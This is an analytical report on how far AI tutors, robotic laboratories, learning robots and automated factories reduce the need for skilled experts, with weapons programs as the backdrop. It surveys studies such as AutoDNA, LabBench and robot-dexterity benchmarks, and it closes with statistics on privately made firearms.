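*Real-Time Intelligent Coaching Versus Human Expert Instruction in Surgical Skills Training* (Shah, Mashayekhi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed three randomized trials with a total of 281 medical students who had no surgical experience. In a 2022 trial, students with an AI tutor did much better than those with a human expert, scoring 0.14 compared with −0.62. In a 2025 trial that used the same scale, the students with a human expert did slightly better, at −0.20 compared with −0.32. The third trial used another measure and found no significant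 difference. Because the results are so inconsistent, an average of the trials means little.

*Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction* (Hanna, Gad and colleagues, 2026) combined four studies with 268 participants and found an advantage for AI of 0.20 points on a seven-point scale. That may be too little to matter in practice, and it depended mainly on one study with a high risk of bias. In their review, Shah and colleagues found that AI tutoring slightly reduced mental effort overall, but Hanna and colleagues found that it increased the kind of effort that does not help people learn. Hanna and colleagues favor combining AI with a human teacher, though they say this also needs proper testing.

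Neither review shows that an AI tutor is as good as a surgeon, but even an uncertain tie suggests that a beginner can learn some fine movements without an expert in the room. By contrast, the laser builders in Collins's study had to visit or telephone someone who had already succeeded.

These tutors, however, depend on a simulator that can measure every movement, a task that is the same each time, and software trained on data from surgeons of different abilities. Biologists could create similar conditions for common laboratory techniques, and would have good civilian reasons to do so. Doing so for a rare weapons task would be much harder, because few experts are available and a small difference between the practice task and the real one could make the training useless.

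### Teams and experienced users

Some AI tools are beginning to collect knowledge from more than one person. Cho and colleagues mention earlier studies in which AI models gathered information from employees across an organization. The Harvard headset system also stores summaries of past experiments, which it can use to plan new ones. Tools like these could preserve some know-how when an employee leaves, but a new team would still have to learn to work together.

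None of the wet-lab trials tested whether AI would help a group to divide up a large project, or to notice when one member's work had caused a problem for another. Active Site blocked email and messaging, and Los Alamos kept its participants apart, because both wanted to measure what one person could do with AI.

The trials also left out people with experience. Hong and colleagues think trained scientists may get more from AI than beginners do, because they can ask better questions and recognize a wrong answer. But experienced people have less to learn, so they could benefit less even if the final result is more dangerous. Nobody appears to have published a wet-lab trial that would settle this. According to METR, such trials would be substantially harder to run. Experts are harder to recruit than students, and when a team attempts something new, no established procedure exists for judging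 its success.

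## Can a robotic laboratory run without trained staff?

In a robotic laboratory, machines do the work that a beginner with an AI tutor still has to do by hand. In some of these laboratories, AI also chooses the experiments and interprets the results. The most advanced can run for days while people do little more than refill supplies and empty the waste. But trained people built them, and still repair them and check their results.

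AutoDNA, at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, is probably the most impressive example in biology so far because of the length and variety of the work it carried out. Its builders described it in *Nature* in November 2026. According to a Chinese news report on the paper, 网易科技's *刚刚，上海交大AI原生实验室AutoDNA登上Nature* (2026), AutoDNA coordinated more than 20 kinds of instrument to store a digital message in DNA and read it back exactly. The run took about 203.5 hours and 11,382 machine steps. The message was probably short. *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the experiment, in which the message was a single sentence from Stephen Hawking.

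A robotic laboratory works in a loop. It chooses an experiment, turns the plan into machine instructions, runs them, reads the result and revises the plan. Each stage replaces a different human skill.

### Choosing the experiment

An experienced scientist usually decides what to try next. AutoDNA divides this job among AI agents. One plans the experiment, one searches the literature, one tracks supplies, and one suggests why a result was disappointing. Wu and colleagues asked the agents to find a way to make DNA with the highest possible yield and, after that, in the shortest time. Over four rounds of changes, the yield of each step rose from 93% to 98%. In the fifth round the agents tried to save time, but the yield fell slightly and they stopped. The final yield was about the same as those human experts had published.

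Ginkgo Bioworks, an American biotechnology company, has a much larger automated laboratory. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes how the two companies connected an AI model to it and had the model look for a cheaper way to make a protein without living cells. In two months the system tested more than 36,000 different mixtures, or about 600 a day. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* reports that the system cut the cost by about 40% from an earlier benchmark set by a Stanford laboratory.

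When the team gave GPT-5 some new ingredients, it tried to use as many of them as it could. A scientist working by hand would not have time to test many ideas like that. At 600 tests a day, a bad idea wastes very little time, so the number of tests can partly make up for a lack of judgment.

In both cases people had already chosen the goal and given the AI a number to improve. Finding a question worth asking is harder. Eve, a robot scientist originally built for drug discovery, now does some of this at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. Chalmers' *Från hypotes och experiment till nya upptäckter* (2026) explains that researchers updated Eve with large language models and automated reasoning, and gave it a huge amount of knowledge about baker's yeast. Eve identified biological questions, recommended experiments to answer them and used the results to refine its knowledge.

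AI is still much weaker at choosing the next experiment than its successes suggest. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested AI agents on 20 decisions from the records of real laboratories working on drugs and genomics. The agents received the records that existed just before each decision and had to propose the next step. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, met 40.8% of the grading criteria, and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one.

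The scoring criteria were based on the laboratory's actual decisions, so an agent could lose points for a different but sensible choice. But Reilly and colleagues found that one-sentence hints were enough to show that the agents had the necessary knowledge. The agents seem to struggle to notice which records matter. If so, someone with a little experience could get much better decisions from the same model than a beginner could, by telling it where to look.

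### Turning the plan into machine instructions

A technician can use experience to fill gaps in a written procedure, but a robot needs instructions for every movement. In older automated laboratories, a specialist had to program those instructions.

AutoDNA's agents read the instruments' manuals and turn each function into a simple command with a description in ordinary language. When Wu and colleagues tested the system without these descriptions, the AI produced only a vague outline that no machine could run. With them, it wrote a working program for a test that detects particular DNA sequences and, without being told to, added an instruction to close the tubes before heating them.

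Procedures often omit details such as closing a lid. This one is easy for an AI model to fill in, because the model has probably seen it many times in training. The result is weaker evidence about details that only one laboratory knows.

The agents made mistakes too. One program left out a liquid transfer, so two instruments would have worked on empty containers, but the agent found and corrected the error. AutoDNA also runs its programs in a simulation first. In one case, the simulation showed that a program would have taken a reading before the sample was in the instrument. In a commentary that 网易科技 summarizes, the Stanford data scientist James Zou recommends such simulations because real experiments are expensive.

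A program that looks right can still fail when the robot runs it. AutoLabs, another system that turns text into robot instructions, loaded its instructions for four of five experiments and had occasional trouble with the fifth. R&D World reports that the robot could carry out only two of the five in full. The test used one instrument in one laboratory, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens elsewhere.

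A University of Toronto team has tried to automate part of the setup. Its system, Self-Building Labs, is meant to identify what a laboratory cannot yet do and add that ability. DeepTech深科技's *多伦多大学团队提出“自建实验室* (2026) describes three AI agents that share a digital twin, a virtual copy of the room and its equipment. The first turns a scientific goal into experimental steps. The second builds the twin, converts the steps into commands for that room, and tries to develop any skill the robots lack. The third looks for possible collisions and spills in the twin and writes safety rules to prevent them.

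The team tested the system by making quantum dots, which are tiny crystals that give off light. The system wrote 236 commands for a robot that measures out liquids. A robotic arm then moved a tray of samples in 19 stages through a sealing machine and into an optical reader. The arm could not insert the tray while holding it by its long side, so it set the tray on a stand and picked it up by the short side. Nobody had told the system to divide the work this way.

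Scientists at Stepnogorsk faced a larger version of this problem when they spent three years adapting a process to a different plant. The Toronto system adapted its movements to the room, but it did not have to find out why a known process gave a different result there, which is usually the slower part of the job.

### Doing the work

Robotic laboratories mostly avoid the need for somatic tacit knowledge instead of imitating it. They use trays and tubes of standard sizes and keep equipment in known positions, so the machines need little of a technician's feel. Sensors can supply some of the feel they do need. The Toronto team found that small errors in the digital twin mattered when the arm had to place something to within a millimeter, so the robot used cameras and force sensors to correct its movements as it worked.

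OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) gives an unusually direct comparison between a robot and people doing the same lab work. GPT-5 proposed changes to a standard method for copying DNA in bacteria, and scientists carried them out. A robot then tried both the original method and one of the improved versions. The improved version worked 2.13 times as well as the original when the robot used it, close to the 2.39 times that people achieved. But with either method, the robot produced only about a tenth as many bacterial colonies as people did.

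OpenAI suggests several improvements, including to the robot's precision with liquids, its temperature control and "the nuances of manual cell handling". The first two are engineering problems, and the last sounds like tacit skill. The robot was good enough to show which method was better, but someone who needed as many colonies as possible would have done the work by hand.

Machines have the advantage in endurance and coordination. AutoDNA can combine several experiments into one run, which cut one search for a better method from about 24 hours to less than seven. When three people requested different experiments at once and two of the experiments needed the same heater, the system found another instrument that could do the heating and rewrote the program. In an ordinary laboratory, a manager who knows all the equipment would do this.

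People also look at the bench before they start, though few technicians would call this a skill. According to 张 (2026), in *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试*, Google's wet-lab system, VERID, instead uses a continuously updated digital twin that records where the robot's arm is, what each container holds and how many disposable tips are left. Before sending a command, VERID checks that the robot will not hit anything, draw from an empty container or use the wrong one. It has to check the bench again when the AI changes its plan.

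The longest and largest of these runs did not involve living cells. AutoDNA worked with DNA and RNA, and the Ginkgo project made its protein in a cell-free mixture. Robots can work with living cells, as Eve has with yeast and OpenAI's robot has with bacteria, but the tenfold difference in colonies is a reason not to assume that AutoDNA's success will carry over to cells.

### Reading the result and revising the plan

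A scientist needs training to read a result and skepticism to decide whether to believe it. Google's system shows why the skepticism matters. Its aim, according to Google Research's *Grounding AI agents in biological reality*, is rapid cycles of molecular design in which agents learn from real experiments. In one search that 张 describes, the system identified a molecule as an improvement, but a control (a comparison sample that shows what happens without the effect being tested for) revealed that the molecule was not really recognizing its target. The system then changed its design rules and did better in the next round.

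Without the control, the loop could have run for many more rounds, improving a molecule that did not work, because a robotic laboratory repeats a mistake as efficiently as any other step.

Chance results can mislead the loop in the same way. When scientists in the OpenAI project retested the eight most promising changes to the method, many had a smaller effect than at first. According to OpenAI, some of these methods were very sensitive to small variations, so one unusually good result could advance a whole group of them to later rounds. Repeating each test would reduce this problem but would take more time and supplies.

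Messy data are hard to interpret. In November 2026, OpenAI introduced BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine tasks that test how well AI agents interpret raw experimental data. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* explains that everyday laboratory work involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations. Earlier tests relied on charts and images chosen for scientific papers, which may leave out this ambiguity. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but that models are still not reliable laboratory assistants.

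Authors choose images for their papers that show something clearly, but a technician has to work with whatever the machine produces. Good scores on published images may therefore make AI look more useful at the bench than it is.

Some failures have no visible signs. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists silent failures, contamination, mixed-up samples and slow changes over time among the dangers for automated biology. For example, a machine that dispenses slightly too little of a clear liquid may still record the step as complete, and an AI can then read the resulting data perfectly and reach the wrong conclusion.

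Human judgment does not catch every error either. The A-Lab in Berkeley, which makes new materials rather than biological samples, reported in 2023 that it had produced dozens of new materials in a few days. Outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, and the paper later needed a correction (Sisson, 2026, *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*). The human authors had missed or misjudged these problems before publishing.

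### The people who remain

The people behind these systems describe a fairly similar set of remaining jobs.

| Laboratory | What people still do |
|---|---|
| AutoDNA | Build and configure the laboratory, prepare and refill supplies, clear waste, fix some equipment failures, interpret some results |
| Google's wet-lab system | Review the molecular designs, check the plans, supervise the robot |
| Eve | Set priorities, interpret the wider context, develop research programs, uphold ethical rules |
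| Self-Building Labs | Supply photographs and equipment details, supervise, check the system on site |
| A-Lab | Deal with jams, spills and shortages, improve the machines, choose what to study, verify results |

*Installing* the system takes the widest range of skills. The first AutoDNA paper had twelve authors, from an institute for computer systems and a school of chemistry, and the study of Eve had seven. These numbers are only a rough guide to staffing, since they may include people who did no building and omit some who did. But they suggest that the work takes a small team of specialists, which is far fewer people than a weapons program employed but far more than one beginner. Some of the work is improvised. Early on, the A-Lab team had to attach a fake finger to a machine so that the robots could press its start button.

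*Calibration* means checking that a machine delivers the volume or temperature it reports, and adjusting it if it doesn't. Someone has to repeat this as equipment wears. OpenAI listed temperature calibration as one possible reason for its robot's low colony count, so even a robot that follows its instructions exactly may need an expert to find out why it underperforms.

*Repair* becomes more important as runs get longer. If a system had an independent one-in-10,000 chance of failing at each step, it would complete 11,382 steps without a failure only about a third of the time. The A-Lab runs unattended overnight, but Sisson reports that it stops when a rack jams or a sample spills. A graduate student then gets an alert, logs in from bed and uses the laboratory's cameras to try to fix the problem. One person can look after many experiments this way, but has to know the laboratory well.

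*Restocking* takes the least skill. AutoDNA alerts people when supplies run low, so an assistant could do most of this work after brief training, and a general-purpose robot might eventually do it. Preparing the supplies is more demanding, because a mistake could spoil everything that follows.

The first AutoDNA paper said that people intervened in the DNA storage run only to refill supplies. In later accounts, 网易科技 adds that people cleared waste, and Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, notes that they also prepared materials, dealt with a few equipment failures and interpreted some results. These accounts may describe different experiments, but they show how easily the phrase "without human intervention" can overstate how automated the work was.

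*Judging* what the laboratory should do, and whether to believe its results, remains the job of senior people. The synthetic biologist Julius Lucks, whom Turner quotes, questions whether AutoDNA has enough human oversight, which is partly a concern about safety. A laboratory that can run without a supervisor may still ought to have one, so the table may include people even where the machines could run without them.

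The A-Lab now runs experiments about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, according to Sisson. Even if it needs as many people as an ordinary laboratory, each of them gets far more done. A project could therefore need far fewer skilled people, even if it still needs some.

### What scientists think a machine would miss

Many scientists doubt that AI could take over their own work. *Beyond the Desk* is based on interviews with 12 people with hands-on jobs in fields including biochemistry, neuroscience and nuclear fusion, and on visits to most of their workplaces. The scientists gave three main reasons for not using AI more: a mistake could ruin an expensive experiment or hurt someone, their workplaces made AI tools hard to use, and they did not think AI could match their tacit knowledge.

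One example was touch, which experienced fusion researchers use to tell whether a tiny fuel capsule is right. *Beyond the Desk* points out that a text-based model cannot learn this feeling from writing, and that video would not record it either. Another example was knowledge of a particular place. A field roboticist at a remote volcano had to improvise with the materials available to get an experiment working. A rodent neuroscientist, whose work included implanting sensors in the brain, considered the surgery too risky to allow for AI error.

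These are good reasons to doubt that one machine could soon do every kind of laboratory work. They are weaker evidence about robotic laboratories, because the researchers chose people whose work was physical and hard to standardize. Most of those people were also thinking of chatbots such as ChatGPT when they talked about AI. A force sensor gives a robot information that a chatbot lacks, although nobody in these projects has shown that such a sensor can match a fusion researcher's sense of touch.

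The scientists also had a personal stake in the question. One wanted to keep doing "the actual work" herself, which is a preference about her job as well as a judgment about machines. But when the interviewers asked what future assistants could do, some wanted help with hands-on chores and with organizing the whole laboratory's knowledge. They were more willing to hand over particular tasks than responsibility for an experiment.

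A robotic laboratory does not need to match their senses if its builders can redesign the experiment around standard containers and measurements. The AutoDNA team did this for DNA, much as the makers of the egg scanner avoided having to inspect a live chick. This approach would not work on a volcano, and the delicate surgery may also be hard to simplify. *Beyond the Desk* notes that robotic arms for handling liquids are also still expensive and inflexible, so most university laboratories do this work by hand.

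### Setting one up, or hiring one

A laboratory that needs no staff during a run may still be far beyond a beginner's ability to build. Instruments from different manufacturers often use different programming interfaces. Zou warns that without a common standard, every autonomous laboratory could become a custom engineering project, and methods that work in one would be hard to move to another.

Several groups are trying to remove this obstacle. Anthropic's *Previewing the Model Hardware Standard* (2026) describes a common way for AI agents to control laboratory and factory equipment. The company says connecting equipment usually takes weeks or months, and that its standard reduces this to hours or minutes. In some cases, agents can also recover from hardware errors without help.

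If that holds up outside the first group of partner laboratories, it will remove one of the most specialized jobs in setting up a robotic laboratory. But it covers only devices that already have a programmable interface, and somebody still has to choose, buy, install and calibrate them. The Toronto system could help with some of the planning, but it too started with information from researchers about their equipment, and DeepTech深科技 reports that experts supervised its later chemistry experiments. These projects make setup easier for people who already know what a working laboratory looks like, but they have not shown that anyone else could do it.

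Hiring a laboratory avoids all of this. Talamanou, in *Your Weekly TechBio News*, describes Ginkgo's Cloud Lab, which gives customers remote access to more than 70 instruments. A customer can submit a procedure in ordinary language, and an AI agent immediately checks whether the laboratory can run it and quotes a price. The customer needs no manual skill or knowledge of the machines.

The customer of such a service still has to supply a sensible procedure, which many of the beginners in the Active Site trial did not have. An AI model could write the procedure for them, and AutoDNA is designed to accept a goal from a non-expert. A beginner would then need only to describe the goal and recognize whether the answer was any good, though Google's false success showed that recognizing a good answer is harder than it sounds.

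Turner distinguishes the expertise a laboratory contains from the expertise its user must bring. Automation can greatly reduce the expertise the user needs while leaving the laboratory as dependent on experts as before. He also points out that the AutoDNA study neither shows that beginners could do dangerous work nor measures how much the system would help them. The experts who tested these laboratories already knew what a good request and a plausible result looked like.

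Researchers could measure the difference by repeating a trial like Active Site's with harmless tasks and giving one group a robotic laboratory. Nobody appears to have published such a trial. The robotic laboratory would probably help participants with laboratory work much more than a chatbot did, because they would no longer have to do the work by hand. The remaining failures would probably come from bad requests, faulty machines and results that nobody in the group knew how to question.

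## Can robots and automated factories replace skilled makers?

A skilled machinist notices much more than the drawing of a part shows. According to one account from Los Alamos, machinists there judged a part partly by its smell and the sparks that came off it. A newcomer with the same drawing and machine would see the same sparks but would not know whether they were a reason to stop.

Sensors can pick up most of these cues. A camera can record sparks, a microphone can record the sound of a cut, and a chemical sensor can detect some smells. Interpreting the signals is harder, because someone has to match them to the quality of the finished part, either by asking a machinist or by collecting enough good and bad parts for a computer to learn the difference. A factory that makes 10,000 brackets a month will soon have enough examples, but a workshop that makes a few unusual parts a year may never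 have them.

An automated machine may not need the same cues as a person. A machinist watches the sparks partly because he can't measure a part while he is cutting it. Many modern machines can pause and measure the part with a probe. This shows the part's size more directly than sparks do, but it won't detect damage below the surface.

### How a robot learns a manual skill

Factory robots have worked by repeating programmed movements for about sixty years. This works well if every part arrives in the same place, but a robot that has to fold a crumpled shirt can't use the same movements every time. Newer robots learn such tasks in several stages, much as an apprentice does.

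The first stage is *demonstration*. A person guides the robot's arms through the task, or operates them remotely, while the robot records its movements and camera footage. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks quotes the roboticist Benjie Holson, who says that people typically record a 10-to-30-second activity hundreds of times.

Engineers then train a model to connect what the robot sees with what it should do. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, describes how Google researchers did this in 2023. They took a language model that could interpret images and trained it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations. Given a camera image and a written instruction, the model produced numbers for the position and rotation of the robot's gripper.

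A robot trained only by imitation often succeeds about half the time. Physical Intelligence's *π\*0.6* (2025) explains why it is hard to do much better. The robot makes a small mistake, such as gripping a cup slightly too low, which puts it in a situation that none of the demonstrations covered. A bigger mistake is then more likely, and the errors build up until the robot fails.

*Correction* addresses this problem. An expert watches the robot work and takes over when it goes wrong, so the robot also learns to recover from its own mistakes.

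In the last stage, *practice*, the robot repeats the task by itself and learns from the results. The hard part is working out which movement caused a failure. For example, a robot making espresso may fail to fit the coffee holder into the machine because it picked the holder up at the wrong angle several seconds earlier. Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, trains a second model to estimate at each moment how close the robot is to finishing. If the estimate drops just after the robot grasps the holder, the grasp was probably the mistake.

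Robots can also practice in a simulation, where failures do no damage, but what they learn there may not work in the real world. *ACE-CaP-0* (2026) tested this with a robot that had to plug a charger into a socket. An AI model developed one version of the robot's control program in simulation and then transferred it to the robot. That version failed in every trial because it couldn't pick up the plug. The simulated camera gave cleaner images than the real one and had no blind spots at close range. When the AI could switch between the simulation and the real robot as it worked, the final program succeeded in all 30 trials.

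These methods can capture a skill that nobody has put into words, because the demonstrator only has to perform it. Polanyi's cyclist could have an entirely wrong theory of balance and still provide good training data. The skill is stored as a very large set of numbers in a model, and it is about as hard to explain in that form as it was for the person who demonstrated it. A company can copy those numbers to a thousand robots, though, which it can't do with a machinist's skill.

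*ACE-CaP-0* describes a different approach, in which an AI model studies the demonstrations, writes an ordinary, readable computer program for the robot, and revises it after each attempt. The finished program runs without the AI. To compare ways of teaching, the team varied the kinds of help the AI could request with the charger. With written advice alone, the program succeeded in 60% of trials. The rate was 73% when the AI could also watch videos of a person doing the task by hand, and 87% when it had recordings of a person moving the robot's own arms instead of the videos.

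This fits the usual account of tacit skill, since the demonstrations supplied something the written advice left out. But the team developed only one program under each condition, so luck may explain some of the difference. When the AI received the advice and the recordings all at once, before it had tried anything, the rate was only 53%.

### What the best robots can do

The best results come from robots trained on the task being tested. Physical Intelligence reported in November 2025 that its robot had made espresso drinks from 5:30 a.m. to 11:30 p.m., folded 50 items of laundry it had never seen before in an unfamiliar home, and assembled 59 boxes for a chocolate factory.

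In April 2026, another American company, Generalist AI, introduced a model called GEN-1. The Robot Report says it averaged 99% success on the company's tasks, compared with 64% for its predecessor and 19% for models without general training beforehand. If a washer slipped in the robot's grip, the robot could put it down and pick it up again, or pass it to its other hand. Generalist also published videos of robots repeating several delicate tasks hundreds of times in a row. Both companies chose their own tests, so their results show what a robot can do after careful preparation and probably overstate how well it would do on a task someone else picked.

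Independent tests of general-purpose AI models have been much harder. The robotics company XDOF had models control two robot arms in 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2% of the time, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. It was also the first model to tie a knot or spread out a T-shirt in this test. Other models had failed to spread out the T-shirt in all 143 earlier attempts.

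*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) tested the older of these two models on eight real robots without demonstrations. The model reliably picked up rigid objects and put them down, but it was much worse at folding cloth and never managed to insert a plug.

| System | Preparation | Task | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEN-1 | About an hour of robot data per task | The company's own delicate tasks | 99% on average |
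| *ACE-CaP-0* | Demonstrations, simulation and practice | Eight tasks, including uncapping a bottle | 221 of 240 trials |
| π*0.6 | Demonstrations, correction and practice | Espresso, laundry and boxes | Over 90% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | General-purpose model | 16 two-armed tasks | 41.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Written guidance only | Moving rigid objects | 17 of 18 trials |
| GPT-6 Astra | Written guidance only | Folding cloth | 2 of 4 trials |
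| GPT-6 Astra | Written guidance only | Inserting a plug | 0 of 11 trials |

In the plug tests, a program trained through demonstrations and practice succeeded in all 30 attempts, while a very capable model without that training failed in all 11. The comparison is rough because the robots and AI models were different, but it suggests that general intelligence is a poor substitute for experience when a task depends on precise contact.

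General-purpose models are also slow. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, a humanoid robot spent about 90% of each run waiting for the model to respond, and one attempt to move an object took over an hour. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) reports that 30 seconds of simulated movement took 250 decisions, averaging about 40 seconds each, or almost three hours in total. The simulation paused during each decision, but in a real workspace a hot pan would keep cooking and a dropped tool would keep falling.

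These limits may not last. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines the results of many robot tests. It found no measurable progress on precision tasks between August 2025 and August 2026, then a very sharp rise in the next three months. In one test on real robots, the best system now finishes one in ten of the hardest tasks, and each success takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115. Playground calculates that if the pace of those three months continues for a year, the best system will finish about nine in ten. At the slower pace of the past two years, it would finish only about a quarter. Three months is a short time to base a forecast on, and most of the jump came from two models released eight days apart.

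Progress has also been uneven. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts at controlling a simulated humanoid. It played every melody correctly on a toy piano, but no model in the test finished with any laundry in the washing machine. In late November, 新浪科技's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026) reported that both leading models had scored zero for physical control in a new test based on real jobs, such as making coffee and milk tea.

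Most of these tasks are easy for an adult, so they reveal little about crafts that take years to learn. Surgery is a better comparison. In 2025, a team at Johns Hopkins University reported that its robot had carried out one stage of gallbladder removal on eight pig gallbladders outside the body. The stage involved 17 tasks, including placing clips and cutting between them, and the robot completed all of them on every gallbladder without a surgeon taking over. It was slower than a surgeon, and the tissue did not bleed or move with a patient's breathing. Even so, the robot had learned a professional skill from videos of surgeons working on pig tissue, and could adapt it to organs that differed in shape.

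### Brooks on touch

Rodney Brooks, a longtime roboticist who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thinks today's humanoid robots will not learn human dexterity. He argued in September 2025 that companies were training them mainly on video, which leaves out touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. Some of them detect the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip.

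In an experiment at a Swedish laboratory, a woman needed seven seconds to take a match from a box and light it. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled and dropped matches, and took about four times as long.

Brooks argues that AI can't yet learn dexterity from huge amounts of data, as it learned speech, images and language. For those, he says, engineers could use existing technology for recording and transmitting sound, pictures and text. There is no equivalent for touch that can record what a machinist feels and play it back to someone else, and researchers don't yet know what such a recording would have to contain. Brooks expects the first profitable humanoid robot with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away.

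Recent failures partly support him. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports that the model could not directly sense the load on a robot's joints. In one test, a robotic hand's fingers stalled under load during repeated attempts to grasp an object, and the attempt stopped when the hand reached 62°C. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* also found that the model struggled to coordinate several fingers around an object. A column on the Chinese site DoNews attributes some of the difficulty to speed. It estimates that fingers need to correct their grip 20 to 100 times a second to hold a slipping object, while a leading language model updates its plan only once or twice a second.

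But the woman with numb fingertips did light the match. She could still see and feel forces in the rest of her hand, and she made up for the missing information by working slowly. A robot with cameras may be able to do the same. For example, GPT-6 Astra once used a robot's free arm to point a camera at the mouth of a vase so it could see where the other arm was putting a flower. Slowness is a serious drawback for a company that pays by the hour, but it may not matter much to someone who needs only a few parts.

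Developers have also made progress on the kind of tasks Brooks had in mind. He cited Holson's "humanoid Olympics", a list of 15 challenges that included hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out. Three months later, Physical Intelligence published its own "Robot Olympics" and reported that its model could solve several very difficult manipulation tasks after further training. The result doesn't refute Brooks's objection that robots learn one task at a time and do not generalize well.

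The company's next model, π0.7, did better in this respect. The Decoder reports that it folded T-shirts with 80% success on an industrial robot for which nobody had collected any folding data. According to Physical Intelligence, experienced human operators did about as well when they first tried the task on that robot. But Holson had already pointed out that folding shirts needs little sense of touch, because a robot can see whether it has hold of the cloth. A better test of Brooks's argument would be a task where cameras cannot see the important information, such as fitting two metal parts closely together.

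Brooks was writing about robots that would take over human jobs without any change to the work, but factories often change the work. His example is warehouses, where soft packaging and suction grippers developed together, so a robot can pick up a parcel without fingers. Similarly, a fixture can hold a part in the right place every time, which removes much of the need for touch.

### Goldberg on the shortage of data

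Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks robots have far too little data to learn from. In *How to Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025), he estimates that the words and images used to train large AI models represent about 100,000 years of data. Nobody has anything close to that amount of data on robots handling objects.

The 100,000-year figure makes the shortage easy to picture but doesn't show how much data a robot needs. A person learns to use their hands in far less time, and a robot that starts with a general-purpose AI model already has some knowledge of objects and instructions. Goldberg proposes using conventional engineering to build robots that are useful enough for companies to buy, then collecting data while the robots work. He has a commercial interest in this approach as the chief scientist of Ambi Robotics, which makes such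 robots, but many other machines have improved in the same way.

Developers have since reduced the data they need for each new task. Robotics and Automation News (2026) reports that GEN-1 needs about an hour of robot data. DoNews says that GR00T 2, a model from the chip company NVIDIA, reached an average success rate of 95% after five demonstrations. These figures leave out the much larger amount of data used to train the models beforehand, as GEN-1's developer makes clear by comparing it with models that had no such training. *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap* (Goldberg and Euchner, 2026), an interview published in January 2026, still described a massive shortage of data.

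Both sides may be right, because a company can collect the general data once and then teach each new skill with fairly little extra effort. Robots for weapons work could learn to handle tools and parts from civilian jobs. But a newcomer with no experts to record would have to let the robot learn the specialized steps by trial and error, which takes time, uses up material and requires a reliable way to tell a good part from a bad one.

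### From a drawing to a finished part

Most machine shops don't need a robot with human dexterity, because a computer-controlled machine already moves the cutting tool. The remaining skill lies mainly in planning and setting up the job. After an engineer designs a part on a computer, someone has to choose the tools, decide the order of the cuts and work out how to hold the metal. Software then calculates each tool's path and simulates the job to check for collisions.

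Software now does nearly all of the calculation that programmers had to do for early numerically controlled machines, and it is starting to make some of the choices too. The British company CloudNC sells an AI assistant that it says can do up to about 80% of the programming for some parts within minutes. The remaining 20% probably includes the decisions that most need a machinist, such as how to hold an awkwardly shaped part without bending it.

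People who don't know how to machine a part can also order it from online manufacturers such as Protolabs and Xometry. They upload a design, get an automatic quote and receive the part within days. The supplier still employs machinists or buys from workshops that do, just as a remote laboratory employs trained staff.

Setting up a job takes about as much skill for one part as for a thousand, so automation saves less work in the small batches that a weapons program might need than in mass production. Robots that learn quickly could reduce this difference. In *ACE-CaP-0*, the AI took 2.6 hours to develop its most reliable program for plugging in a charger, although people still had to provide demonstrations and reset the equipment. If the same method worked for machining, a workshop could reasonably spend that long preparing to make a batch of ten parts.

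### Factories with nobody on the floor

Some factories run for long periods without workers on the production floor. People call them "lights-out" factories because machines don't need light the way people do. In the best-known example, robots at the Japanese company Fanuc have built other robots since 2001, reportedly for up to 30 days at a time without supervision. In 2024, the Chinese company Xiaomi opened a highly automated plant in Beijing that it says can make ten million smartphones a year.

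These factories make a narrow range of products in large numbers, from parts that arrive in standard sizes. A factory without workers on the floor can still depend on hundreds of skilled people elsewhere. Engineers design the product and the production line to suit each other, then spend months finding and fixing faults. Technicians maintain the machines, and engineers have to change the line for a new model. Fanuc already employs the people who know how to set up such a plant because it is one of the world's largest makers of factory robots.

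Even companies with plenty of money and engineers can automate the wrong things. In 2018, while Tesla was struggling to produce its Model 3 car, Elon Musk admitted that the company had relied too much on robots. One robot kept failing to pick up the fluffy fiberglass mat it was supposed to place on each battery pack. Musk asked what the mats were for and got different answers from different teams. It took people who understood the whole car to find, through tests, that the mats made no audible difference to noise inside it, so Tesla removed them, which eliminated the robot's task.

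### Guns made at home

Machines have already reduced the skill needed to make one kind of weapon, the privately made firearm, or "ghost gun". This is a gun made by someone without a manufacturer's license, and it usually has no serial number. Gunsmiths have always been able to make guns at home, but in recent years kits, 3D printers and small computer-controlled machines have made this possible for people with much less training.

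Figures from the US Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives suggest that the practice spread quickly. In 2017, police sent the bureau 1,629 suspected privately made firearms for tracing. In 2021 they sent 19,273, almost 12 times as many, and in 2023 more than 27,000.

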